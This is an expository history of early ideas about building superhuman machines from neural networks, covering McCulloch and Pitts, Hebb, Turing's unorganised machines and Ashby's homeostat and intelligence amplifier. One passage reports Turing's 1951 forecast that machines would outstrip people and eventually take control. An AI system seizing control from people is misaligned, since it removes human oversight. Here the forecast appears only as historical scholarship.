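# Early expectations that ultraintelligent machines would be built from neural networks

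## Two ways to build a thinking machine, as they stood around 1950

Between the late 1940s and the mid-1960s, a number of scientists came to expect that machines would one day equal or surpass human intelligence. Some of them expected the first such machine to be a neural network, a large set of simple units called artificial neurons. Each neuron combines its inputs and gives an output that depends on the result, and the strengths of the connections between neurons can change with training. The British statistician I. J. Good made the best-known statement of this expectation in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. Because designing machines is itself an intellectual activity, Good expected an "intelligence explosion", a runaway improvement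 that would begin once machines could design better machines than people can.

Other researchers looked to programs that apply explicit rules. Good (1959) described the choice between the two, which was already familiar, in *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, a lecture he had given at IBM in December 1958. One could try to imitate the physiology of the brain, at least to some extent, or one could analyse the activities that people call intelligent, such as playing chess or proving theorems, and write programs to carry them out on a general-purpose computer. Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus traced the same split to the early 1950s in *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain* (1988). In their account, one camp used the computer to manipulate symbols and took problem solving as its model of intelligence, while the other used it to simulate neurons and took learning as its model.

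The two approaches were not clearly divided at the time. Good was in favour of both kinds of work, and both approaches drew on the same 1943 paper.

### The McCulloch-Pitts neuron

The neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch and the logician Walter Pitts started from the observation that a nerve cell either fires or does not. "This neuron is firing now" is therefore either true or false, and logic already had rules for combining such statements. To describe nerve cells with logic, McCulloch and Pitts simplified them heavily in *A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity* (1943). Their neuron fires when a fixed number of its excitatory inputs, the threshold, are active at the same time, but a single active inhibitory input prevents it from firing. A signal takes one unit of time to cross from one neuron to the next, and the wiring never changes.

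In the notation that later became standard, each input to a neuron has a weight, and the neuron fires if the weighted sum of its inputs reaches its threshold. For example, a neuron might have two inputs, each either 1 (firing) or 0 (silent), and each with a weight of 1.

| First input | Second input | Sum | Output, threshold 2 | Output, threshold 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
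| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

With a threshold of 2, the neuron fires only if both inputs fire, which is the logical operation AND. With a threshold of 1, it fires if at least one input fires, which is OR. If the second input is inhibitory and the threshold is 1, the neuron computes "the first and not the second".

Larger networks come from feeding the output of some neurons into others. McCulloch and Pitts gave the example of an illusion in which a cold object that touches the skin briefly produces a feeling of heat, whereas a longer touch feels cold from the start. They supposed one receptor for heat and one for cold, and wrote down when two further neurons, standing for the two sensations, should fire. The "cold" neuron fires if the cold receptor was active at both of the last two moments. The "heat" neuron fires if the heat receptor was active one moment ago, or if the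 cold receptor was active three moments ago and silent two moments ago. If the cold receptor fires only at moment 0, the "cold" neuron never fires, and the "heat" neuron fires at moment 3. If the cold receptor fires at moments 0 and 1, the "cold" neuron fires at moment 2, with no warmth before it. With the conditions written as formulas, McCulloch and Pitts could assemble the network from the elementary pieces, working outward from the innermost bracket.

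They proved that the method is general for networks without loops. The behaviour of each such network can be described by a logical expression, and for any expression that is false when all the inputs are silent, there is a network that behaves as the expression describes. The condition is needed because a neuron that receives no input will not fire. The expression "not the first input" fails this condition on its own, but a network can still compute it if it includes an extra neuron that is always active.

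Networks with loops are harder to analyse and can do more. Activity can circulate in a loop indefinitely, so what the network does now may depend on something that happened at any time in the past. McCulloch and Pitts added that a network equipped with a tape and the means to read and write on it can compute exactly the numbers that a Turing machine can. A Turing machine is the idealised computer that Alan Turing described in 1936, which reads and writes symbols on an unlimited tape according to a finite table of rules. McCulloch and Pitts said this result was easily shown and gave no proof.

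All of this concerns what a network can do once somebody has wired it correctly. It doesn't explain how the right wiring could come about when nobody knows the logical expression in advance, as is the case for most of what people do with their brains. McCulloch and Pitts discussed learning but gave no method by which a network could learn a task. They imagined a connection that is at first ineffective and becomes effective if it is active when the receiving neuron fires. They used this idea to prove that a network with fixed wiring and loops could behave in the same way as one with changeable connections, so that their calculus would cover both.

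### Hebb's rule and the cell assembly

Six years later, the Canadian psychologist Donald Hebb offered a principle of learning for brains, not machines. In *The Organization of Behavior*, Hebb (1949) proposed that when one cell repeatedly or persistently takes part in firing another, some growth or chemical change makes the first cell more effective at firing the second. He guessed that the small knobs where one cell touches another grow larger, but said the rest of his theory did not depend on this. Hebb knew of the mathematical work on networks and thought it promising. He wrote that it had so far had to simplify the psychological problem "almost out of existence", but he did not mean this as a criticism, since it aimed to develop methods that could later deal with more complex data.

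Later modellers often write the rule as

Δw = η · x · y

where w is the strength of the connection, x and y are the activities of the sending and receiving cells (1 or 0), and η is a small positive number that sets the speed of learning. Hebb himself gave no formula, so the following numbers are only an illustration. Let cell B have a threshold of 1. Cell C has a connection to B of strength 1 and can fire it unaided. Cell A has a connection of strength 0.4 and cannot. Now let A and C fire together several times, with η = 0.1. On each occasion B fires, because of C, and the connection from A grows by 0.1. After six occasions it has reached 1.0, and A alone can fire B. B has come to respond to A because A was regularly active when B fired.

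The change depends only on the two cells at either end of the connection, which makes the rule plausible for a brain and easy for a machine to compute. But this also seriously limits the rule as a training method. Because the change doesn't depend on whether B was right to fire, the network picks up whatever regularly occurs together, useful or not. In the simple form above, connections can also only get stronger. Brown (2020), in *Donald O. Hebb and the Organization of Behavior*, found in Hebb's unpublished papers that his master's thesis had contained a more balanced version, in which an excited cell also reduces its discharge to inactive cells. Brown also found that by 1934 Hebb had worked out a role for inhibitory connections, which he later dropped. Hebb's student Peter Milner restored inhibition in the 1950s.

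Hebb used the rule to explain how a perception could hold together when the cells involved are scattered through the brain. Seeing an object excites a particular set of cells in the visual areas, intermingled with unrelated cells. Some cells in the set happen to be connected to one another. Each time the object reappears, these cells fire together and their connections strengthen, until activity in some of them tends to excite the rest. Hebb called the resulting group, which stands for one idea, a cell assembly.

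An assembly must also stay active for a while after the stimulus, or it could not serve as a unit of thought. The neurophysiologist Rafael Lorente de Nó had argued that activity in a short closed loop would die out within a hundredth of a second. A cell that has just fired needs time to recover, and the circuit fails if the impulse returns too soon. Hebb answered that an assembly resembles an irregular three-dimensional lattice more than a ring, so while one path recovers, activity can continue along another and return later. He estimated that this could keep an assembly active for half a second to a second, roughly as long as people hold one thing in attention. The alternative paths could also allow the assembly to keep working when some of them were damaged.

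The evidence for all this was indirect. If assemblies grow slowly through experience, even simple perceptions should have to be learned. Hebb had raised eighteen rats in complete darkness and then trained them to tell horizontal from vertical lines. They needed 129 trials on average, against 21 for normally raised rats in earlier work by the psychologist Karl Lashley. This result fits the theory, but also many others in which perception improves with practice. It does not show what happens at the junction between two cells, and Hebb admitted that there was no direct evidence for the growth he had postulated.

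### What the stored-program computer offered

Those who wanted to program intelligence had a different resource, the electronic computer that stores its instructions in memory with its data. The mathematician John von Neumann wrote the first widely circulated description of such a machine, *First Draft of a Report on the EDVAC*, in 1945. This design, now standard, owes something to McCulloch and Pitts's theory of the brain. Von Neumann took logical symbolism from them and described the computer's parts as "organs" and "neurons", according to a Carleton College account of his work. Their paper was the only work he cited, according to an article in *Communications of the ACM*.

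The machine nevertheless works quite differently from the brain Hebb described. It fetches one instruction, carries it out exactly, and goes on to the next, unless the instruction sends it to another part of the program because of an earlier result. Given the same program and data, it does the same thing every time. A task whose rules somebody can write down requires little more. For instance, if somebody defines precisely which patterns on a grid of light-sensitive points count as squares and which as circles, a suitable program can sort them. The symbolic approach is to build intelligence from programs of this kind, which apply explicit rules and search to symbols such as logical statements or chess positions.

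Programming a machine to reason was an obviously attractive approach because people can observe some of their own reasoning and turn it into instructions. Good noted in 1958 that most of the work had gone in this direction and had already met with limited success. He also saw that it would be hard to program abilities such as recognising a face. People do this at once without conscious reasoning, and may be quite unable to draw the face, so a programmer has no rules to copy. Imitating the brain might avoid this problem, since it may be possible to copy a structure without understanding it. But nobody in 1950 knew the brain's structure in nearly enough detail to copy it, or knew which of its features mattered.

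Computers were very scarce. Copeland and Proudfoot (1996), in *On Alan Turing's Anticipation of Connectionism*, note that in 1948 the only working electronic stored-program computer was a tiny pilot version of a machine at Manchester. Turing still saw that year that a computer could simulate a network of neuron-like units and could also be programmed to train it. Belmont Farley and Wesley Clark ran the first such simulation, of a small network, at MIT in 1954.

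A computer can therefore run a neural network, and a network with a tape can, if McCulloch and Pitts were right, do whatever a Turing machine does. If so, the two approaches can compute the same things. They differ in where the machine's skill comes from (rules that a programmer has written, or connections that training has adjusted) and in how long the work takes. Good put the human cortex at about five billion neurons, each with thousands of synapses, the junctions between cells. The brain's neurons all work at once, but a computer that handles the synapses one after another needs five trillion additions to work out a single moment of the network's activity, even with only one thousand synapses per neuron. At a thousand additions a second, roughly the speed of the machines of 1950, that takes more than 150 years.

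### Three separate claims

The expectation that ultraintelligent machines would be neural networks contains three claims that later writers often treat as one: that neural networks can be intelligent, that machines will surpass people, and that they will do so by means of neural networks.

These claims need different kinds of support. The human brain is some evidence that neural networks can be intelligent, provided that artificial neurons capture the properties of nerve cells that matter, which nobody knew in 1950. It is no evidence that machines will surpass people, since a perfect copy of a human brain would only equal one. A researcher who built networks only to test a theory like Hebb's could accept that they can be intelligent without making any forecast. A supporter of the symbolic approach could be confident that machines will surpass people and expect a program of explicit rules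 to do it. Even someone who accepts both claims needs a further argument about which design is likely to succeed sooner before predicting that neural networks will be the means, because a symbolic program might surpass people first.

Good accepted all three claims but did not derive them from one another. He defined the ultraintelligent machine without specifying a design, and his argument for an intelligence explosion requires only that the machine be good at designing machines. He separately stated his belief that the first one would most likely incorporate "vast artificial neural circuitry".

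## Turing's unorganised machines, 1948 to 1951

Turing had the idea of training a network before Hebb's book appeared. After the war he was designing the Automatic Computing Engine (ACE), an electronic computer for the National Physical Laboratory in London. In a letter to the psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby, probably written in 1946, he said he was more interested in "producing models of the action of the brain" than in the practical uses of computing (printed in Copeland 2004, *The Essential Turing*). Turing allowed that the brain may change its circuits by growing new nerve fibres, but he thought the ACE could model this by changing its stored data, without any change to the machine itself. He therefore advised Ashby to experiment on the ACE instead of building a special machine. Ashby built one anyway, the homeostat, and thought the ACE could imitate it, according to the Archives Hub summary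 of a later letter.

Turing spent the following year on leave in Cambridge, and in the summer of 1948 he wrote up the results for the laboratory in a report called *Intelligent Machinery*. He took the human infant as his model. He thought it would be unfair to expect a machine straight from the factory to compete with a university graduate, who has had twenty years of contact with other people, many of them trying to change his behaviour. Some parts of the brain, such as the centres that control breathing and sneezing, are definite circuits with definite purposes. But people on the two sides of the English Channel speak different languages because the same parts of their brains were trained differently. Turing concluded that an infant's cortex is an "unorganised machine", which starts out largely random and which training can organise. He described three types of unorganised machine, two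 of them neural networks.

### Random networks and switches

An A-type machine is a network of identical units. Each unit has two inputs, which come from units picked at random, possibly including itself. A central clock divides time into moments, and at any moment each unit is in state 0 or state 1. If x and y were the states of its two input units one moment ago, then

new state = 1 − x · y

The unit is 0 if both inputs were 1, and otherwise it is 1. In logic this is NOT (x AND y), or NAND, and networks of NAND units can carry out every other logical operation. Turing gave an example with five units:

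| Unit | Inputs from | Moment 0 | Moment 1 | Moment 2 | Moment 3 | Moment 4 | Moment 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 and 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 3 and 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 4 and 5 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 3 and 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 2 and 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Unit 5 takes its inputs from units 2 and 5. Both are 1 at moment 0, so unit 5 becomes 0. Every other unit has at least one 0 among its inputs and becomes 1. At moment 5 the network returns to its state at moment 3, so from then on it alternates between two states. Any A-type machine must eventually repeat itself, because N units have only 2^N possible states. Five units have 32, but twenty have more than a million, and Turing expected large networks to behave in very complicated ways. He considered the A-type about the simplest possible model of a nervous system with randomly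 arranged neurons, but it can't learn.

To make such a network trainable, Turing put a switch on every connection and called the result a B-type machine. Each switch consists of three more units of the same kind. Two of them form a memory by inverting each other, so if one is 1 and the other is 0, they stay that way. The third unit lies on the connection and combines the passing signal x with the stored digit m to give 1 − x · m. If m is 1, the switch turns every 1 into a 0 and every 0 into a 1. If m is 0, the switch outputs 1 whatever comes in, which effectively cuts the connection, since the unit at the far end then depends only on its other input. If the two memory units start in the same state, they change together at every moment, and the switch alternates between its two settings.

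In another version of the switch, two extra inputs let a trainer set it from outside. The trainer can then start with a random network and disable the connections that the task does not need. As far as Copeland knows, Turing was the first person to consider building computing machines out of trainable networks of randomly arranged, neuron-like units.

Turing claimed that B-types, with suitable settings, enough units and enough time, would "do any required job". In particular, a large enough B-type could become a universal machine, which can run any program within the limits of its memory. He left out the proof because it lay too far from his main argument.

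### The exclusive-or problem

Copeland and Proudfoot pointed out in 1996 that the claim is false for B-types as Turing defined them. Their test case is exclusive-or, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. They invited readers to try designing a B-type that computes it, to see the difficulty for themselves.

The failure follows from the switch settings. When the switches on both of a unit's connections invert, the unit computes 1 − (1 − x)(1 − y), which is OR. When one connection is cut, the unit copies the other input, and when both are cut, it always outputs 0. In all these cases, changing an input from 0 to 1 can never change the output from 1 to 0, so the same is true of any network of these units, whatever its size and whether or not it has loops. But exclusive-or requires such a change, because when the first input is 1, switching on the second must switch the output off. The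 network still cannot compute exclusive-or if the outside signals enter without passing through a switch, because switching on an input can then never switch an output on, and exclusive-or requires that change too.

Copeland and Proudfoot solved this problem by putting two switches in series on every connection. Two inversions cancel out, so the signal can now pass unchanged, and the second switch can still cut the connection. Such a network can do anything an A-type can.

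Craig Webster had worked with Bruce Webster on a B-type simulator for Copeland and Proudfoot. In Compucology's *Copeland and Proudfoot miss the mark*, he objected that the double switch wastes six units on the work of a plain connection, and he preferred to leave some connections without a switch. His other essay, Compucology's *Unorganized machines and the brain*, includes a small network with both switched and plain connections. The network computes OR, but it computes exclusive-or instead when the trainer changes a single input from 1 to 0.

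Either change restores the missing logical operations. Webster's needs fewer units but gives the trainer no control over the plain connections, while double switches keep every connection adjustable. Webster also complained that a 1999 article by Copeland and Proudfoot in *Scientific American* had presented the double switch as Turing's own design, though Copeland openly explained the problem and the change to the definition in 2004. Webster correctly disputed a smaller claim by Copeland and Proudfoot, that somebody must keep interfering with a switch to make it alternate between its settings. By Turing's description, a switch alternates by itself if it starts in the right state.

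This dispute is about what a B-type could do with the right settings, but Turing had no algorithm for finding them. Trying every combination is feasible only for the smallest networks, since a hundred two-way switches have 2^100 combinations. Webster used a genetic algorithm, which scores a population of random networks on a task and repeatedly breeds new ones from the best. He credited Turing with the idea. Turing's report does mention "genetical or evolutionary search", but as the way nature finds combinations of genes that survive, and he did not apply it to B-types.

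Copeland and Proudfoot thought the main obstacle was the switches, which could only be changed in all-or-nothing steps. Later training methods succeeded by changing the strengths of connections, or some equivalent, by small amounts, so that a network could approach the right settings gradually. Turing seems not to have considered such small changes.

### Training by reward and punishment

Training a B-type through two inputs on every connection would also be unlike teaching a child, because nobody teaches a child by adjusting individual nerve connections. Turing noted that the training of children depends largely on rewards and punishments, and he thought that two inputs, one for reward and one for punishment, ought to be enough for a machine. He tried this out on P-type machines, which are Turing machines rather than neural networks. A P-type has no tape, and its table of rules has gaps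 in it.

The machine is always in one of N numbered situations. In each situation it performs a fixed action and then moves to one of two situations. From situation s, their numbers are the remainders when 2s and 2s + 1 are divided by N. The machine goes to the first if a certain digit is 0 and to the second if it is 1. In some situations this digit comes from a memory unit, or from a "sense" input through which the teacher can communicate without rewarding or punishing. In the others it comes from a table entry that training can change, and all these entries are uncertain at first.

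One of Turing's examples has five situations, and in situation 3 the machine performs an action called B. Suppose that it gets there for the first time and picks the digit 0 at random. Twice 3 is 6, which leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 5, so the machine goes to situation 1. If the teacher then gives a reward, the entry changes as follows:

| Event | Entry for situation 3 | Next situation after 3 |
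|---|---|---|
| Before the first visit | Uncertain | 1 or 2, at random |
| The machine picks 0 | Tentative 0 | 1, unless a punishment intervenes |
| The teacher gives a reward | Definite 0 | 1, permanently |

A punishment instead of the reward would have made the entry uncertain again, and the machine would have picked a new digit on its next visit. When Turing worked through some of this machine's behaviour, it soon got stuck alternating between situations 3 and 1, performing B, A, B, A, until he broke the cycle with a punishment.

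Each reward or punishment affects all the tentative entries at once, so if the machine does well despite some bad choices, a reward makes those choices permanent too, and no later punishment can undo them.

Turing nevertheless turned a larger P-type with an added external memory into a universal machine, working with pencil and paper. The finished machine's only kind of instruction was to take two digits p and q from the memory, store 1 − pq somewhere else, and go to the next instruction. It thus did everything with NAND, the operation that the units of an A-type perform.

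Turing began training the machine by punishing it continuously, varying some of its sense inputs, and recording its actions over thousands of moments, until he could work out the structure of its table. He then decided how to fill each uncertain entry. Finally, he let the machine wander through its situations, rewarding the right choices and punishing the wrong ones. In effect, the rewards and punishments were a slow way of entering a program he had already written. Turing called the technique "perhaps a little disappointing" because it was not much like teaching a child.

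Turing hoped to do better once he could run both the simulation and the teaching on an electronic computer, and look in from time to time like an "inspector of schools". But when he had access to a computer at Manchester, he used it to study biological growth. Copeland found no sign that he ever simulated a neural network on it.

Charles Galton Darwin, the director of the National Physical Laboratory, dismissed the report as a "schoolboy's essay" unsuitable for publication. It first appeared in print in 1968, fourteen years after Turing's death. By then the American psychologist Frank Rosenblatt had developed his own trainable networks, called perceptrons. Copeland and Proudfoot concluded that Rosenblatt had apparently never heard of Turing's networks, although he presented the perceptron at a symposium at the National Physical Laboratory in 1958. Turing anticipated part of Rosenblatt's work,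 but there is no evidence that he influenced it.

### Programs and search in the same report

In the same report, however, Turing saw very little point in building accurate electrical models of nerves. He compared it to making cars that walk on legs instead of using wheels. Electronic computer circuits already seemed to him to have the essential properties of nerves, and they were much faster.

Turing thought that an intelligent machine needed both discipline, by which he meant carrying out orders exactly, and initiative, by which he meant whatever else intelligence requires. A computer already has extreme discipline, so one method was to try to add initiative by programming it to do more and more kinds of job and gradually letting it make more of the choices, until its behaviour followed from a few general principles. The other was to start with an unorganised machine and try to instil both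 qualities together. He recommended trying both methods.

Much of what Turing wrote about initiative belongs to the symbolic approach. He observed that many problems amount to finding a number with a certain property. Even finding a suitable computer program has this form, since one can assign a number to every program. But the number would normally lie between 2^1000 and 2^1,000,000, so trying the numbers in order is hopeless. Turing suggested building a system of logic into the computer and having it search through possible proofs until it proved a theorem that gave a solution. He expected further research on machine intelligence to be largely about searches of this kind, and he took the success of evolution as some confirmation that intellectual activity consists mainly of search.

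Greif (2018), in *The Action of the Brain*, compared Turing with Ashby and found that neither fits neatly into the later camps, one focused on symbols and the other on bodies and their environments. The 1946 letter supports this reading, since Turing proposed in it to study changing nerve circuits with a program.

### The child machine and the forecast of 1951

Turing returned to the idea of educating machines in his best-known paper on machine intelligence, *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950). In it he introduced the imitation game, in which a machine tries to pass as human in a typed conversation, and forecast how well machines would play it by the year 2000. At the end of the paper he proposed building a machine that could play it well by writing a program to simulate a child's mind, which would be simpler than one to simulate an adult's, and then educating it. He reported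 that he had experimented with one such "child-machine" and had taught it a few things. According to Copeland and Proudfoot, this was a P-type.

Turing's child machine is a proposed way to make a machine intelligent, and it does not require a neural network. Turing noted that opinions might differ on whether to make the child machine as simple as possible or to build in a complete system of logical inference from the start. In this paper he hoped that machines would eventually compete with people in all purely intellectual fields, which falls short of saying that machines would surpass them.

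Turing went further in a talk of about 1951, *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*. He argued that machines could be built to simulate the human mind's behaviour very closely, including its mistakes and its occasional new and interesting ideas. The machine would again need an education, which should come from a schoolmaster who knew nothing of its inner workings. The mechanic who had built it would keep it running but take no part in the teaching. Otherwise the builder could choose experiences that simply put the machine into a form he had planned beforehand. Turing regarded this as a gross form of cheating, though his own method with the P-type in 1948 would have broken the rule.

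The talk describes a machine that keeps a chronological list of everything it has said or heard, and of every move it has made in games such as chess and Go. It also has "indexes of experiences", which might include an alphabetical list of words with the times they occurred and a list of patterns on a Go board. To make a choice, the machine looks up features of the present situation in its indexes, finds what it did in similar situations and whether the outcome was good or bad, and chooses accordingly. If the indications conflict, it might at first follow the majority, and later use an index to investigate which way of choosing works best. The schoolmaster has two keys, one for pleasure and one for pain. A tape of random digits keeps the machine's behaviour from depending entirely on its experience.

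This design uses explicit records and a procedure for consulting them instead of artificial neurons, so in that respect it is closer to the symbolic approach. But the machine gets its knowledge from experience rather than from a programmer's rules, and its pleasure and pain keys clearly derive from the P-type's two inputs.

After describing the machine, Turing assumed for the sake of argument that such machines were possible and considered the consequences. He expected intellectuals to oppose them for fear of losing their jobs, but thought they were probably mistaken, because there would be plenty to do trying to keep up with the machines. Once machine thinking had started, it would probably not take long to "outstrip our feeble powers". The machines would not die, and they could sharpen their wits by talking to one another, so people should expect them to take control at some stage, as in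 Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872).

This is an unambiguous forecast that machines will surpass people, provided that people can build them at all. Turing argued for it in a few sentences, gave no date, and did not make Good's later point that machines could design better machines. His argument does not depend on neural networks, which he had discussed in a 1948 report without predicting that they would surpass people. He had no obvious need to connect the forecast to neural networks, since he believed that a computer could imitate a network and that a large enough network could be organised into a computer. He gave no reason to expect that either would surpass people first.

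## Cybernetics: Ashby's intelligence amplifier and von Neumann's measure of the brain

Ashby, who had built his own machine instead of experimenting on Turing's computer, was a leading figure in cybernetics. The American mathematician Norbert Wiener had named the field in a 1948 book and defined it as the study of control and communication in living organisms and machines. Its central idea was feedback, in which the effects of a system's actions influence what it does next. A feedback loop can run through nerve cells, electrical circuits or a computer program, so cyberneticians did not have to choose between neural networks and explicit rules. In the 1950s Ashby and Wiener both argued that machines could outdo their makers, and von Neumann made numerical comparisons between the brain and the computer, but none of them predicted that the first machine to surpass people would be a neural network.

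### The homeostat

Ashby wanted to explain how an animal can adapt its behaviour to surroundings that its nervous system was not fitted to in advance. He proposed that the nervous system changes its own settings until they work. He built the homeostat to test this reasoning and described it in *Design for a Brain* (Ashby, 1952).

The homeostat has four units, each with a pivoted magnet on top. Each unit sends the other three a current proportional to its magnet's distance from the central position. Each incoming current passes through one component that sets its direction and another that sets what fraction of it gets through. The magnet then turns according to the sum of the incoming currents. This changes the unit's own output, which moves the other magnets and changes their outputs in turn.

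With some settings, all four magnets settle in the centre and return there if pushed, but with others they swing outward faster and faster. When a magnet has swung out by about 45 degrees, a relay closes and a switch in that unit steps to its next position, changing the direction and strength of the incoming current. Ashby took the values for each position from a published table of random numbers. The switch keeps stepping at regular intervals until a setting brings the magnet back. Each of the four switches has 25 positions, so the machine has 25^4 = 390,625 combinations of settings.

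Two units are enough to see how this works. Let x₁ and x₂ be the positions of the two magnets, with 0 as the centre. A simplified model, which is not Ashby's own, is

dx₁/dt = −x₁ + a · x₂

dx₂/dt = −x₂ + b · x₁

where a is the effect of the second magnet on the first, and b is the effect of the first on the second. The magnets settle if a · b is less than 1 and run away if it is greater. Suppose that the switch controls a, and an operator controls b by hand:

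| Event | a | b | a · b | Magnets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | −2 | −4 | Settle |
| The operator reverses b | 2 | 2 | 4 | Run away |
| The switch steps once | 1.5 | 2 | 3 | Run away |
| The switch steps again | −1 | 2 | −2 | Settle |

Ashby did this experiment on the real machine. After he first reversed the connection, the switch happened to reach a stable setting at its first step. Before the reversal, pushing the second magnet up had moved the first up too, but now it moved the first down. The machine had compensated for one reversed connection by reversing the other. When Ashby reversed the connection again, the switch took three steps to reach a stable setting.

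He also tried complications he had not thought of when he built the machine. In one test he joined two magnets with a light glass fibre so that they had to move together. This made the machine unstable, and it stepped through its settings until it reached some that were stable. When Ashby lifted the fibre away, the machine became unstable again, because its new settings were stable only with the fibre in place.

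Ashby called a system of this kind ultrastable and compared it with an aeroplane's automatic pilot. If an engineer connects an ordinary automatic pilot to the wing flaps the wrong way round, it will increase any small roll until the plane crashes. A homeostat connected the wrong way round would also increase the roll at first, but the growing roll would make it change its settings until it reached one that levelled the plane. Ashby calculated that an ordinary system with a thousand variables needs at least a thousand correctly adjusted settings to be stable, whereas the designer of an ultrastable one has to specify only about six things, because the system adjusts its own settings.

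The homeostat resembles a neural network in that its units add up their inputs and the strengths of its connections change. But it has nothing like Hebb's rule or Turing's rewards to guide the changes. A setting that almost works gets no preference over one that fails badly, and the machine does not get better at finding settings with practice. A later computer simulation, described by Battle in *Ashby's mobile homeostat*, took longer to find a working setting as the number of units increased.

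### Amplifying intelligence

Ashby had presented the homeostat as a model of how animals adapt. Four years later, he argued in *Design for an Intelligence-Amplifier* (Ashby, 1956), a chapter of *Automata Studies*, that a machine built on the same principle could solve problems too difficult for any person, and that people could start building one immediately. TIME magazine brought the idea to the general public in *Intelligence Amplifier*, comparing the machine to a bulldozer's engine, which amplifies the driver's muscle power.

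Ashby thought that civilisation had become too complicated for people to understand, and that looking for a genius to run it would not help much. Intelligence tests had found few people with an IQ above 150 and nobody above 200. Romans who needed more physical strength might similarly have thought of breeding stronger slaves, but the great increase in power came from the steam engine. A workman in the 1950s could use a thousand horsepower, although his own muscles supplied only about a tenth of one. An intelligence amplifier with the same ratio, ten thousand to one, would give a person of average intelligence an IQ of a million. This number cannot be taken literally, since an IQ compares a person with other people, but it shows how far beyond human ability Ashby thought machines could go.

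An engineer who wants to amplify intelligence needs to know what it is. Ashby asked only how people get answers to problems, and declined to discuss the "real" nature of intelligence. He observed that it is easy to produce answers if wrong ones are allowed too. The equation cos²x + sin²x = 1 has 13 symbols. If each could be any of 50 letters and signs, there are 50^13 possible sequences, or about 2^73, so about 73 binary digits are enough to encode the equation. Molecules in air turn left or right at random when they collide. Ashby calculated that if these turns are read as binary digits, a cubic centimetre of air produces the equation more than a hundred thousand times a second. A child who doodles may also write the equation, but will just as readily write that the sum equals 2. With mathematical experience, the child stops writing the false versions. Ashby concluded that getting an answer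 means selecting it from the possibilities, and that intelligence, for his purposes, is the power to select appropriately.

Ashby then considered the obvious objection that a device built to make selections can select only what its designer built it to select, so it can do no more than the designer can. He replied that a medieval engineer could have argued in the same way that no machine worked by a man could ever give out more work than the man put in. Yet a stoker who shovels coal into a furnace can keep a whole factory running without violating the conservation of energy, because his small effort releases the much larger energy of the coal.

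Selection can also happen in two stages. A gardener chooses a sieve, for example, and the sieve then separates the stones from the soil. To show that the second stage can involve more selection than the first, Ashby used the measure from information theory, in which choosing one of N equally likely possibilities takes log₂ N bits. Suppose someone who needs a plumber knows only two, Brown and Green, and decides to ring Green. That choice is 1 bit. It determines which number a secretary then finds among the 50,000 in the telephone directory, which is a selection of 15.6 bits.

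Ashby proposed automating this by connecting a device to the part of the world that has the problem. The designer builds the device so that it can come to rest only if a chosen condition is met. Until then, it keeps disturbing the world with changes from a random source, such as a noisy vacuum tube, so the two can come to rest together only in a state that meets the condition. The homeostat works this way, and its condition is that its four magnets are centred. Ashby's more ambitious example was an economy with fewer than 100,000 people unemployed, fewer than ten violent crimes a week and a minimum family income of more than £500 a year. People would specify these aims, and the machine would find an organisation of society that achieved them.

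To support the design, Ashby proved that if the system settles permanently, it will settle in a state that meets the condition. The design also needed the system to settle within a useful time, but his theorem does not guarantee that it will settle at all.

In the telephone example, the secretary can make a 15.6-bit selection because somebody has compiled a directory. Without one, she would have to ring numbers at random. A machine that goes beyond its designer must also get information from somewhere, and in Ashby's design it comes from the world's response to each trial. According to the editors' introduction to a later reprint of the paper, in the chapter *Brains, Intelligence, Creativity, and Genius*, Ashby had already argued in an article about chess machines that a machine able to use information from its own experience can eventually show more design than its designer put in, and that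 its true designer is the person together with the environment. This answers the objection well, but it makes the amplifier depend on trials. In the economic example, the machine would have to try a great many bad ways of organising society before it found a good one.

### How long the search would take

Ashby thought the most serious objection was the time this would take, and he spent nearly half the paper on it. If an answer has n components and each can take any of k values, there are k^n combinations to try.

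His first example was chess. He supposed that each side has ten men, each able to move to about six squares, and asked how many possibilities there are in two moves by each side. He counted 6^10 for each move and 6^40 altogether, which would take nearly a billion billion years to examine at a million a second. This would be right only if all ten men moved at once. A player moves one man at a time, so there are about 60 choices a turn and 60^4, or roughly 13 million, possibilities over four turns, which would take 13 seconds at the same rate. The example greatly exaggerates the objection, which still holds because the number of possibilities soon becomes enormous as one looks further ahead.

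Ashby's other calculation is correct. He imagined a problem with a thousand components, each with a hundred possible values:

| Method | Number of trials | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Every combination, one a second | 100^1000 = 10^2000 | About 3 × 10^1992 years |
| Every combination, a million in each microsecond | 10^2000 | About 3 × 10^1980 years |
| One component at a time, one trial a second | 100 × 1000 = 100,000 | A little over a day |

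A machine a trillion times faster makes practically no difference, but finding the right value of each component separately makes an impossible search easy. The fastest possible search, in which every trial rules out half of the remaining combinations, would take about 6,650 trials.

So the amplifier has to adapt part by part, and Ashby needed some reason to think that real problems permit this. A problem with many parts does not always permit it. A lock with three ten-digit dials takes up to 1,000 trials if it gives no sign until all three digits are right, but at most 30 if each dial clicks at its own correct digit. Ashby's condition was that the system must be "reducible", meaning that one part does not depend on another. If two parts do not affect each other, the machine can deal with each on its own. If the first affects the second but not the other way round, it can deal with the first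 and then the second. Ashby added that a variable cannot pass on effects while it stays constant. A system with many variables that are constant for a time therefore divides temporarily into smaller systems, which the machine can deal with one after another.

He said that such variables are common in the physical world, and that there was reason to believe they are common in societies and economies too, though nobody had yet studied the question adequately. He also drew encouragement from the American mathematician Claude Shannon, who had calculated how many relays, or electrical switches, a circuit would need to carry out any logical function. The number was enormous, yet engineers built useful circuits with far fewer, because the functions they wanted tended to separate into simpler ones. This analogy is reasonable but does not establish that economic problems separate in the same way.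 The homeostat itself does not separate into simpler parts, since every unit affects every other.

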